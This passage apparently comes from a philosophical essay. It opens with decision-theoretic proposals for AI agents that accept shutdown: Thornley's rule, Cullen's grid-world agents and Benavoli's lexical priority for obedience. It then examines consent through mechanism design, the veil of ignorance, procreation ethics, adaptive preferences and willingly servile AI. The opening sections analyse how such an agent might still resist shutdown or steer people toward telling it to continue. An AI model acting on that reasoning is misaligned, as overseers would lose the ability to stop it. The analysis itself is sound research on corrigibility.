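Thornley needs a rule for mixed cases like this one anyway, because a useful agent has to make investments that bring a return only if it keeps running. Under the rule he derives from further conditions, the agent adds up its expected utility at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn its user $1 in the first period or invest to earn $3 in the second. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, since the user has the dollar whether the agent runs for one period or two.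 Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

If paperclips count equally at both lengths, the same rule makes the agent in the harder case resist, because resisting scores 0 + 10 and not resisting scores 1 + 3. Thornley replies that surviving after only a token effort would be even better evidence of power. The agent would then prefer the token effort, which in his example raises its chance of a second period only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This reply may be right, but it depends on what the agent believes about its own strength. Thornley also suggests making the agent lose more by resisting, so that fewer such cases arise.

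Ignoring the probabilities can make the agent plan poorly. It would choose the investment even if it had only a 1 per cent chance of reaching the second period. Investing would then earn 3 cents on average, while the alternative would earn a dollar.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents of this type to collect coins in small grid worlds. Thorstad objects that such agents can lose an unlimited amount of performance. In Thorstad's illustration, a history lasts two periods unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent always presses the button to reach more coins. The trained agent presses it half the time, even if the longer history contains a million coins.

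Thorstad compares this to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you didn't pay. That argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case and answers that such reasoning misleads only people who prefer one result to the other, as taxpayers prefer freedom to jail. His agent has no preference between a long history and a short one, so it loses nothing by its own preferences. But the people who use it prefer more coins, so they bear the loss.

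### Lexical priority for the instruction

Benavoli and colleagues propose that an agent put obeying the shutdown instruction above everything else. Their model describes each option by whether the agent shuts down and how well it does its task. They want the agent never to block a shutdown when told to stop, never to cause one when told to continue, and to value its task independently of the shutdown.

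An ordinary utility function can make an agent obey an instruction to stay on or shut down if it gives the agent a bonus B for following whichever instruction it receives. A fixed preference for being on or off would not work, because the agent would then disobey one of the two instructions. B must be larger than anything the agent could gain on its task by disobeying. If a task can be worth anything from 0 to 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. If disobeying would let the agent finish three such tasks, it could gain 30, and a bonus of 11 would be too small.

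Since there may be any number of tasks, no finite bonus is safe in every case. An infinite bonus would make the agent obey, but would also make it useless. Infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7, so an obedient agent would value good and bad work equally.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic utility, which ranks options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. The agent accepts any instruction to stop, even if its task suffers greatly, and still does its task well when told to continue. Designers would do better to build this order in than to rely on the agent learning it. If the training data do not record which instruction was in force, the agent will learn a fixed preference for whatever people chose more often.

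The model assumes that the agent knows whether it is obeying. If the agent can only estimate the probability that it is obeying, it will give up any amount of its task for the slightest increase in that probability, like the keeper who put drowning risks first. Benavoli and colleagues recognize this problem for a rule such as "do not kill", which could forbid driving because every journey carries some risk of death. They think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid most of the problem, provided, for example, that a qualified pilot is ready to take over when someone switches off an autopilot.

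The model also assumes that the agent cannot influence which instruction people give. An agent that obeys gets the top score for obedience whether the instruction is to stop or to continue. If it could influence the instruction, it would therefore prefer to be told to continue whenever it expected to get more of its task done by continuing. Lexical priority makes the agent accept an instruction to shut down, but does not make it neutral about whether anyone gives that instruction.

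## What agreement shows about consent

An agent that puts a shutdown instruction above everything else accepts being stopped because its designers gave it that preference. It is less clear whether this counts as consent. The same doubt applies when people agree to something because of their upbringing or a lack of alternatives.

The simplest formal account of agreement comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead people with private information to a desired result. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) describes the field's participation constraint, which requires that taking part leave no agent worse off. For expected-utility maximisers, this means that each party must expect at least as much utility from the arrangement as from its own outside option.

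### Agreement before, during and after

Whether an arrangement satisfies the constraint depends on when the parties decide. *A Short Introduction to Mechanism Design* (Pommey, 2024) distinguishes three stages. At the ex ante stage, no party yet knows even its own situation. At the interim stage, each party knows only its own situation. At the ex post stage, every party knows everyone's situation.

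Suppose the last keeper of the station is about to send his successor a private letter about conditions there. An encouraging letter would raise the chance of a good year to 0.9, and a discouraging one would lower it to 0.5. The two are equally likely, so the chance is 0.7 until the letter arrives. The new keeper values going home as much as a 0.6 chance of a good year, so he would sign before the letter arrives but refuse after a discouraging one. Once a bad year had begun, he would rather be at home, whichever letter he had received.

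The lighthouse authority could make the posting acceptable at every stage by compensating the keeper for a bad year. The table shows how much utility a compensated bad year must have for him to agree, whichever letter or weather he gets.

| When he decides | Condition, with b for a bad year | Lowest b |
|---|---|---|
| Before the letter | 0.7 + 0.3b ≥ 0.6 | −0.33 |
| After a discouraging letter | 0.5 + 0.5b ≥ 0.6 | 0.2 |
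| After a bad year has begun | b ≥ 0.6 | 0.6 |

The later he can withdraw, the more the authority has to offer. *Optimal Auction Design for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider Agents* (2021) makes the same comparison for firms bidding to provide a service. Under the interim condition, a firm decides whether to take part before the auction starts. Under the stronger ex post condition, it can still drop out when the customer tries to hire it, so the deal must be worth accepting whatever the other firms bid.

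Consent doesn't require the ex post condition. Someone who insures their house and never has a fire would have been richer without the policy, but they still consented to pay for it. An early agreement is more suspect if one side arranged the timing. The authority is relying on the keeper's ignorance if it expects a discouraging letter and hurries him into signing before the letter arrives.

The constraint also limits what voluntary arrangements can achieve. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a 1979 scheme by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet for funding public goods such as drainage. The scheme produces an efficient result, but participation has to be compulsory because some people who know they place little value on the project would rather stay out. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite later showed that if participation is voluntary and the decision must be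 unanimous, the chance of funding a project approaches zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project could make them all better off.

A failure to agree is poor evidence that no acceptable deal exists. Suppose a seller values an object at 0.4 and a buyer values it at 0.6, but neither knows the other's figure. Each names a price, and they trade halfway between the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If each thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which this seller asks for about 0.52 and this buyer offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although both would have gained at 0.5. In this equilibrium, people trade only when the buyer values the object at least 0.25 more than the seller does. They trade in about 28 per cent of all cases, although both could gain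 in 50 per cent. No other rules for voluntary trade would capture more of the gains on average.

### Worsening the alternative

If the chance of a good year falls to 0.3, the original keeper refuses the station, because 0.3 is less than the 0.6 he gets by going home. If the authority then cancels the supply boat, and his only way home is a crossing that lowers the value of leaving to 0.2, he accepts the same station. The authority has made him willing by making his alternative worse, without changing his preferences among outcomes or improving the offer.

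The keeper's acceptance shows that going home is now worth no more to him than the station, but not how going home came to be so bad. To judge whether he consented, we also need to compare the deal with what he would have had if the authority had behaved properly. That second baseline is 0.6, so the deal leaves him 0.3 worse off.

Robert Nozick discussed this problem in a 1969 essay on coercion. He imagined an owner who beats a slave every day, then one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a task. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick thought that when the two baselines conflict, the one the recipient would prefer determines whether the proposal is an offer or a threat. The slave would prefer not to face beatings at all, so by this rule the proposal is a threat.

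The case is harder if a storm wrecked the supply boat and the authority did nothing to cause it. The station still improves the keeper's position from 0.2 to 0.3, and he may have good reason to be grateful. But if the authority could easily have repaired the station and offered him a 0.7 chance of a good year, it may be exploiting him. Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) argues that a transaction can be exploitative even when both sides agree to it and benefit. On that view, the keeper may have validly consented to an unfair deal.

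Laws and contracts can protect an outside option. In *Property Rights* (2023), a rule-setter gives an agent a menu of rights before the agent deals with a more powerful party, and these rights determine what the agent can fall back on. The best menu needs at most two kinds of right, one of them an option to take control of a resource at a price fixed in advance. A guaranteed passage home at a fixed fare would similarly give the keeper something to fall back on. If the fare lowered the value of going home from 0.6 to 0.55, the authority would have to offer him at least a 0.55 chance of a good year.

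Staying in a place is even weaker evidence of consent than signing a contract. David Hume made this point in 1748 against philosophers who thought people consent to a government by not leaving the country. He compared their view to claiming that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

### Several parties and one mixture

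When several people must all agree, an arrangement has to lie in each person's acceptance region, the set of lotteries that person would accept. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study this problem in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* for decisions about deploying AI systems, where one objection from a safety team or a regulator can stop a release. Each party has a utility for each option and a minimum utility it will accept, which may be the value it places on the system already in use.

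In one of their examples, three parties have to choose among three options.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | The mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Party 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Party 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Parties 2 and 3 reject option 1, party 3 rejects option 2, and parties 1 and 2 reject option 3. But all three accept a lottery that gives the options probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. Party 3's expected utility, for example, is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.32, just above its minimum.

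The parties have agreed only before the lottery is drawn. Whichever option it selects, at least one of them will want to back out, because no single option satisfies everybody. This matters much more if the parties draw once and are bound by the result than if they draw many times, when each party experiences something close to the average. For example, a company might send 90 per cent of its users' requests to a powerful model and 10 per cent to a safer one.

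Mixing two options in a lottery does not always produce agreement. If one party insists on at least a 60 per cent chance of the first option, and the other insists on at least a 60 per cent chance of the second, no lottery satisfies both. Choo and colleagues consider this useful to know because the parties can then look for new options instead of continuing to search for a compromise.

The method finds a lottery that every party accepts, or establishes that there is none, using only the parties' answers about whether they accept a proposed lottery. It presents a candidate to each party in turn. When one refuses, the method locates the boundary of that party's acceptance region, then repeats the process with a new candidate that respects every boundary found so far. To locate a boundary, it mixes an option the party accepts with one it rejects, and varies the mixture until the party's answer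 changes. For example, party 1 accepts option 1 and rejects option 3, and its answer switches at an even chance of each. With three options, two switching points are enough to draw the whole boundary. Utilities and minimum levels must come in steps of some fixed size, because otherwise no finite number of questions would always be enough.

The answers don't reveal a party's utilities and minimum separately. Party 1 accepts any lottery in which option 1 is at least as likely as option 3. A party with utilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and a minimum of 0.4 would accept the same lotteries. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, so either can be used to predict what that party will accept. But the answers can't show whether one party's minimum is more demanding than another's. If a party accepts every option, its answers don't even show which it likes best.

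The boundary also doesn't show how it came to be where it is. If somebody asks the keeper after the supply boat has stopped coming, his answers will correctly place his minimum at 0.2, and a search for a unanimous agreement will treat 0.2 as his standard.

Parties may also lie about their minimums. If party 3 claimed a minimum of 0.38, a mixture of 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23 would still satisfy the other two and would raise party 3's expected utility from 0.32 to about 0.38. If it claimed 0.4, no mixture would satisfy everyone and the deal would fail. Choo and colleagues set strategic answers aside and leave answers with random errors for later work.

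### Agreements that nobody made

When nobody can ask the people affected, or their answers would only reflect their bargaining power, philosophers have asked what people would agree to under fair conditions. In the best-known version, people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they will occupy in it.

John Harsanyi proposed an early form of this test in the 1950s. His chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility, so picks the society with the highest average utility. John Rawls used a similar veil in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but his choosers don't know their chances of ending up in each position. He argued that they would follow a rule called maximin and choose the society whose worst position is best.

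Suppose there are two possible societies, each with three equally large groups, and that we can measure everyone's utility on a common scale.

| | Best-off group | Middle group | Worst-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First society | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Second society | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks the first society because its average is higher, and a chooser who follows maximin picks the second because its worst position is 3 rather than 1. The person, the veil and the societies are the same, so only the rule for choosing explains the difference. A chooser who follows Lara Buchak's risk-weighted rule and squares probabilities scores the first society at 1 + (2/3)² × 3 + (1/3)² × 6 = 3, and the second at 3 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1, or about 3.56. This chooser also picks the second society, in agreement with Rawls, but considers more than the worst position.

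The table simplifies Rawls, who compared people's shares of goods such as income and opportunity rather than their utilities, and gave basic liberties priority. He thought maximin suited this choice, though not ordinary decisions, because the chooser has no sound basis for probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could face an intolerable life under the alternatives. He also thought people should agree only to terms they could keep in good faith if they ended up worst off.

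Harsanyi answered in 1975 with the example of someone in New York who has a dull, badly paid job and receives a good offer in Chicago. Taking it requires a flight, with a tiny risk of a fatal crash. Under maximin, this person would have to stay in New York. Harsanyi also thought that ignorance justified assigning equal probabilities. In the example of the two societies, if the chance of landing in the worst-off group is q and the other two groups are equally likely, an expected-utility maximiser prefers the second society only when q is above 5/9. Equal probabilities make q 1/3, so the maximiser prefers the first society. A chooser with no view about q can't use this calculation.

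Harsanyi also reached a utilitarian formula without a veil. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, state his 1955 theorem. Suppose that each individual and the society as a whole have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

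U(society) = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + b

The theorem doesn't require the weights to be equal, though it seems to derive utilitarianism from a weak condition about unanimity. Coulhon and Mongin point out that it covers only one set of individual preferences at a time, so the weights could change if people's preferences did. To get equal weights, we must also assume that it makes no difference who has which utilities.

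The theorem also rules out maximin. Suppose two keepers want the same post, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving it to either one leaves the other with 0, while tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Maximin, applied to these expectations, ranks the toss above both certain results. A society that satisfies independence can't rank the toss higher, because the toss is a mixture of two results it ranks equally. Peter Diamond used a similar case against Harsanyi in 1967, because many people think the toss is fairer.

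Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, gives another reason for caution. Under certain conditions, if Harsanyi's theorem and a similar theorem about the strength of people's preferences both hold, utilities measured from gambles must match utilities that measure the size of an improvement. The two kinds of utility seem to measure different things, so Hosoya concludes that one of Harsanyi's assumptions is much stronger than it looks.

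Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract does not bind anyone, even if everybody behind the veil of ignorance would choose the same society. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know its value, and learns on Tuesday that it is a masterpiece. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle a buyer to demand the painting for $100 on Wednesday. If the terms of a hypothetical contract are fair, we should follow them because they are fair, and the imagined agreement adds no obligation.

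Rawls could accept much of this. He used the veil to work out which principles are fair by excluding information that people could use to favour themselves. So the veil is a method of reasoning about justice, and how convincing it is depends on how well we can defend its design, including the rule people behind it use to choose principles.

Hypothetical consent has more weight when it is based on an actual person's values. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient can ask what this patient would have wanted. If she has always refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, the fact that most patients would accept one is no reason to think she would. But the surgeon's conclusion is still a prediction about her preferences, and doctors rely on such predictions because the patient can't answer.

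### Consent to being created

Before a person exists, nobody can ask for their consent or infer it from their past values. The participation constraint compares an arrangement with what the agent gets by refusing, but a person who is never created has no outcome to compare, not even one worth 0. The neutral level for existence doesn't supply the missing outcome, because it measures whether adding a life makes the world better, not whether anyone agreed to live it.

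Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that lack of consent is a moral problem. In her example, a rich man can't visit a neighbouring island but wants to share his wealth with the people there, who are already comfortable. He drops gold bars worth $5 million each from a plane, and one breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and may be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks he has been wronged and is owed an apology, and perhaps compensation.

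Shiffrin contrasts dropping the gold with the case of a rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's arm while saving his life. She argues that we may harm someone without consent to prevent a greater harm, but not merely to provide what she calls a pure benefit. She thinks creating a person is like dropping the gold, since nobody suffers by not being created and every life contains burdens. She gives four reasons why hypothetical consent can't solve the problem: nobody faces a great harm if we do nothing, the burdens of life may be severe, the person can escape them only through great hardship, and any guess about what the person would accept isn't based on that person's own characteristics. She doesn't conclude that having children is always wrong, but she thinks it is morally less innocent than people assume.

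One reply is that consent protects people's control over their own lives, and creating someone takes no control away from anybody. This explains why creation differs from forcing an existing person to do something. But it doesn't show that creators owe nothing to those they create, because someone who hides a bomb that injures a child born ten years later has wronged that child. Another reply is that parents often impose burdens on children, such as years of music practice, for pure benefits. Shiffrin could answer that parents have special authority over children who already exist and need somebody to choose for them.

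David Benatar reached a stronger conclusion in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He claims the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over a life that contains pain, and the missing pleasure is no disadvantage. On this view, even a blissful life with a single pinprick is worse than never existing. Benatar thinks a life can be worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting, so he doesn't conclude that people should end their lives.

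His main argument for the asymmetry is that it explains some common beliefs. Most people think we have a duty not to create someone who will suffer terribly, but no duty to create someone who will be happy. We may also be sad about suffering in a distant country, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Elizabeth Harman objected in 2009 that Benatar mixes two kinds of value. If he means that the absence of pain is good for somebody, there is nobody it could be good for. If he means that it is good impersonally, the absence of pleasure seems to be impersonally bad, and the asymmetry disappears. Broome has argued that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because never existing would then have been worse for someone who was never there. Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that being created could be good for a person without being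 better for them than never existing.

Most people say they are glad to be alive, and this is some evidence that their parents gave them something good. It isn't evidence that they consented beforehand, since the man with the broken arm may also be glad of the gold, even though he never consented to the injury.

### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

Suppose the authority stops all boats for several years. At first the keeper still values going home at 0.6 and resents being stranded. After a while he decides that mainland towns are noisy and their people shallow, and he values going home at only 0.2. When the boats return, he accepts a station with a 0.3 chance of a good year. Cancelling the supply boat earlier had the same effect by changing the journey, but this time his opinion of home has changed.

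In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after Aesop's fable, Jon Elster calls changes of this kind adaptive preferences. The person doesn't choose to change and usually doesn't notice it happening. Elster contrasts this with deliberate character planning, in which someone such as a Stoic trains themselves to want what they can have. People with adaptive preferences usually come to think less of what they can't have, whereas those who plan are more likely to learn to appreciate what they can.

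Elster asked why we should judge a society's justice by how well it satisfies people's wants if the society has shaped those wants by restricting their options. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised the same worry about very poor women who report being content with little food or schooling. Their contentment would satisfy any participation constraint, and a government could use it as an excuse to do nothing.

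Preferences also change through experience, which is often good. Elster suggests checking whether a preference reverses when the options return. If the keeper values home at 0.6 again once he can leave freely, his low opinion of it was probably sour grapes. If he still prefers the rock after a summer on the mainland, he may have learned that solitude suits him. The check isn't conclusive, since a preference can outlast the pressure that caused it.

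Others have defended adaptive preferences. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that acting on them can be rational if the person endorses them on reflection, since nearly everyone's tastes are partly shaped by what was available. Elizabeth Barnes warned in the same year that people may use the idea to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. If a contented wheelchair user's testimony counts as mere adaptation, nothing they say could show that their life is good. These are strong reasons not to overrule someone because of where their preferences came from, but they are a weaker defence of whoever restricted the options, since the keeper may be right to stay even though the authority was wrong to strand him.

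### Agents designed to want to serve

The keeper who refused the tonic could judge it by the goals he already had, but an agent whose designers choose its first goals has no earlier goals to judge them by. Suppose designers build an artificial person who assigns a utility of 1 to doing their laundry and 0.1 to anything else. It accepts the work, which it prefers by a wide margin. Nobody has worsened its outside option, and it hasn't adapted its goals to a disappointment.

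Steve Petersen defends the creation of such servants in "The Ethics of Robot Servitude" (2007) and "Designing People to Serve" (2012). His claim covers artificial beings that are persons with the same moral standing as humans. If they truly want to do laundry, they do well by their own standards when they do it, and forcing them into a grander occupation would frustrate them. Humans didn't choose their basic desires either, but got them from evolution and upbringing. The servant also can't easily complain that its designers should have given it other desires, because a person built with very different desires might have been somebody else. The servant's alternative was perhaps never to exist.

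Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reply that willingness can be part of what is wrong. In a 2020 essay, they imagine a conscious probe whose designers have made it eager to die on a scientific mission into the sun. If the probe has the same moral standing as a human, its designers have taught it to value its life far too little. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose giving such systems enough self-respect to appreciate their own worth, and enough freedom to explore other values and perhaps reject the ones they started with.

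Their view resembles Thomas Hill's account of servility in a 1973 essay. Hill describes a wife who always defers to her husband and is happy to do so, but does not recognise that her own interests count equally. He thinks this is a moral failing even if she never wants anything different.

Bales argues in "Against Willing Servitude" (2025) that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. A supporter of this view can explain why ordinary human development is different. Evolution doesn't shape people to serve anyone's purposes, and good parents try to prepare a child to live their own life. The servant acts on its own desires, but its designers chose those desires to make it useful to them.

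Petersen could accept some of these demands and build a servant that loves laundry but knows its worth and would refuse to die for clean shirts. This would answer the objection about self-respect, and some people find that kind of life fulfilling. The demand for freedom would be harder for him to accept, because a servant that can seriously explore other values may stop serving.

Petersen's argument is stronger as a reply to the charge that the servant is badly off than as an account of consent. The servant's designers could have made it agree to almost any terms, including the probe's, so its agreement is very little evidence that the terms are fair.

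### What consent needs besides preference

An agent can prefer an arrangement without consenting to it. A neighbour who would happily lend you his boat has not lent it until he says so. John Locke described a man carried asleep into a locked room, where he wakes to find a friend he has longed to see. He stays willingly, but he couldn't have left, and nobody got his consent to lock the door.

Medical ethics has a more demanding standard. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, requires that people in experiments understand what is involved, choose without force or deceit, and have the legal capacity to agree. They must also be free to stop if continuing seems impossible to them.

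The first requirement concerns information. Suppose the authority tells the keeper that the chance of a good year is 0.7 when it knows that the chance is 0.5. He signs because 0.7 is more than 0.6, but he has not given informed consent to the posting he will get. He may also not have thought of some possibility, such as the authority turning the station into a quarantine hospital. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) distinguishes arrangements that nobody will regret joining from those that nobody expects to regret, given the possibilities they have thought of at the start. An agreement can meet the second standard but fail the first. Consent can be valid despite some gaps in knowledge, since otherwise nobody could consent to anything uncertain. A gap matters more if the other side knew about it and the missing facts would have changed the decision.

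Consent must also be voluntary, and choosing the better option isn't enough to make it so. A bad alternative doesn't rule out consent, since a patient can consent to surgery when the alternative is death. But the authority caused the keeper's difficulty by cancelling the boat, whereas the surgeon didn't cause the patient's disease, so the authority can't rely on the keeper's signature in the way the surgeon can rely on the patient's consent.

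Finally, the person needs the standing to refuse, which means others must treat a refusal as final. If the authority would send the keeper to the station whatever he answered, it isn't relying on his "yes" for permission, even though he prefers to go. A person can have this standing without wanting to use it. A servant designed to love its work might never refuse, but its right to refuse would matter if its preferences changed or its designers had been wrong about what it wanted.
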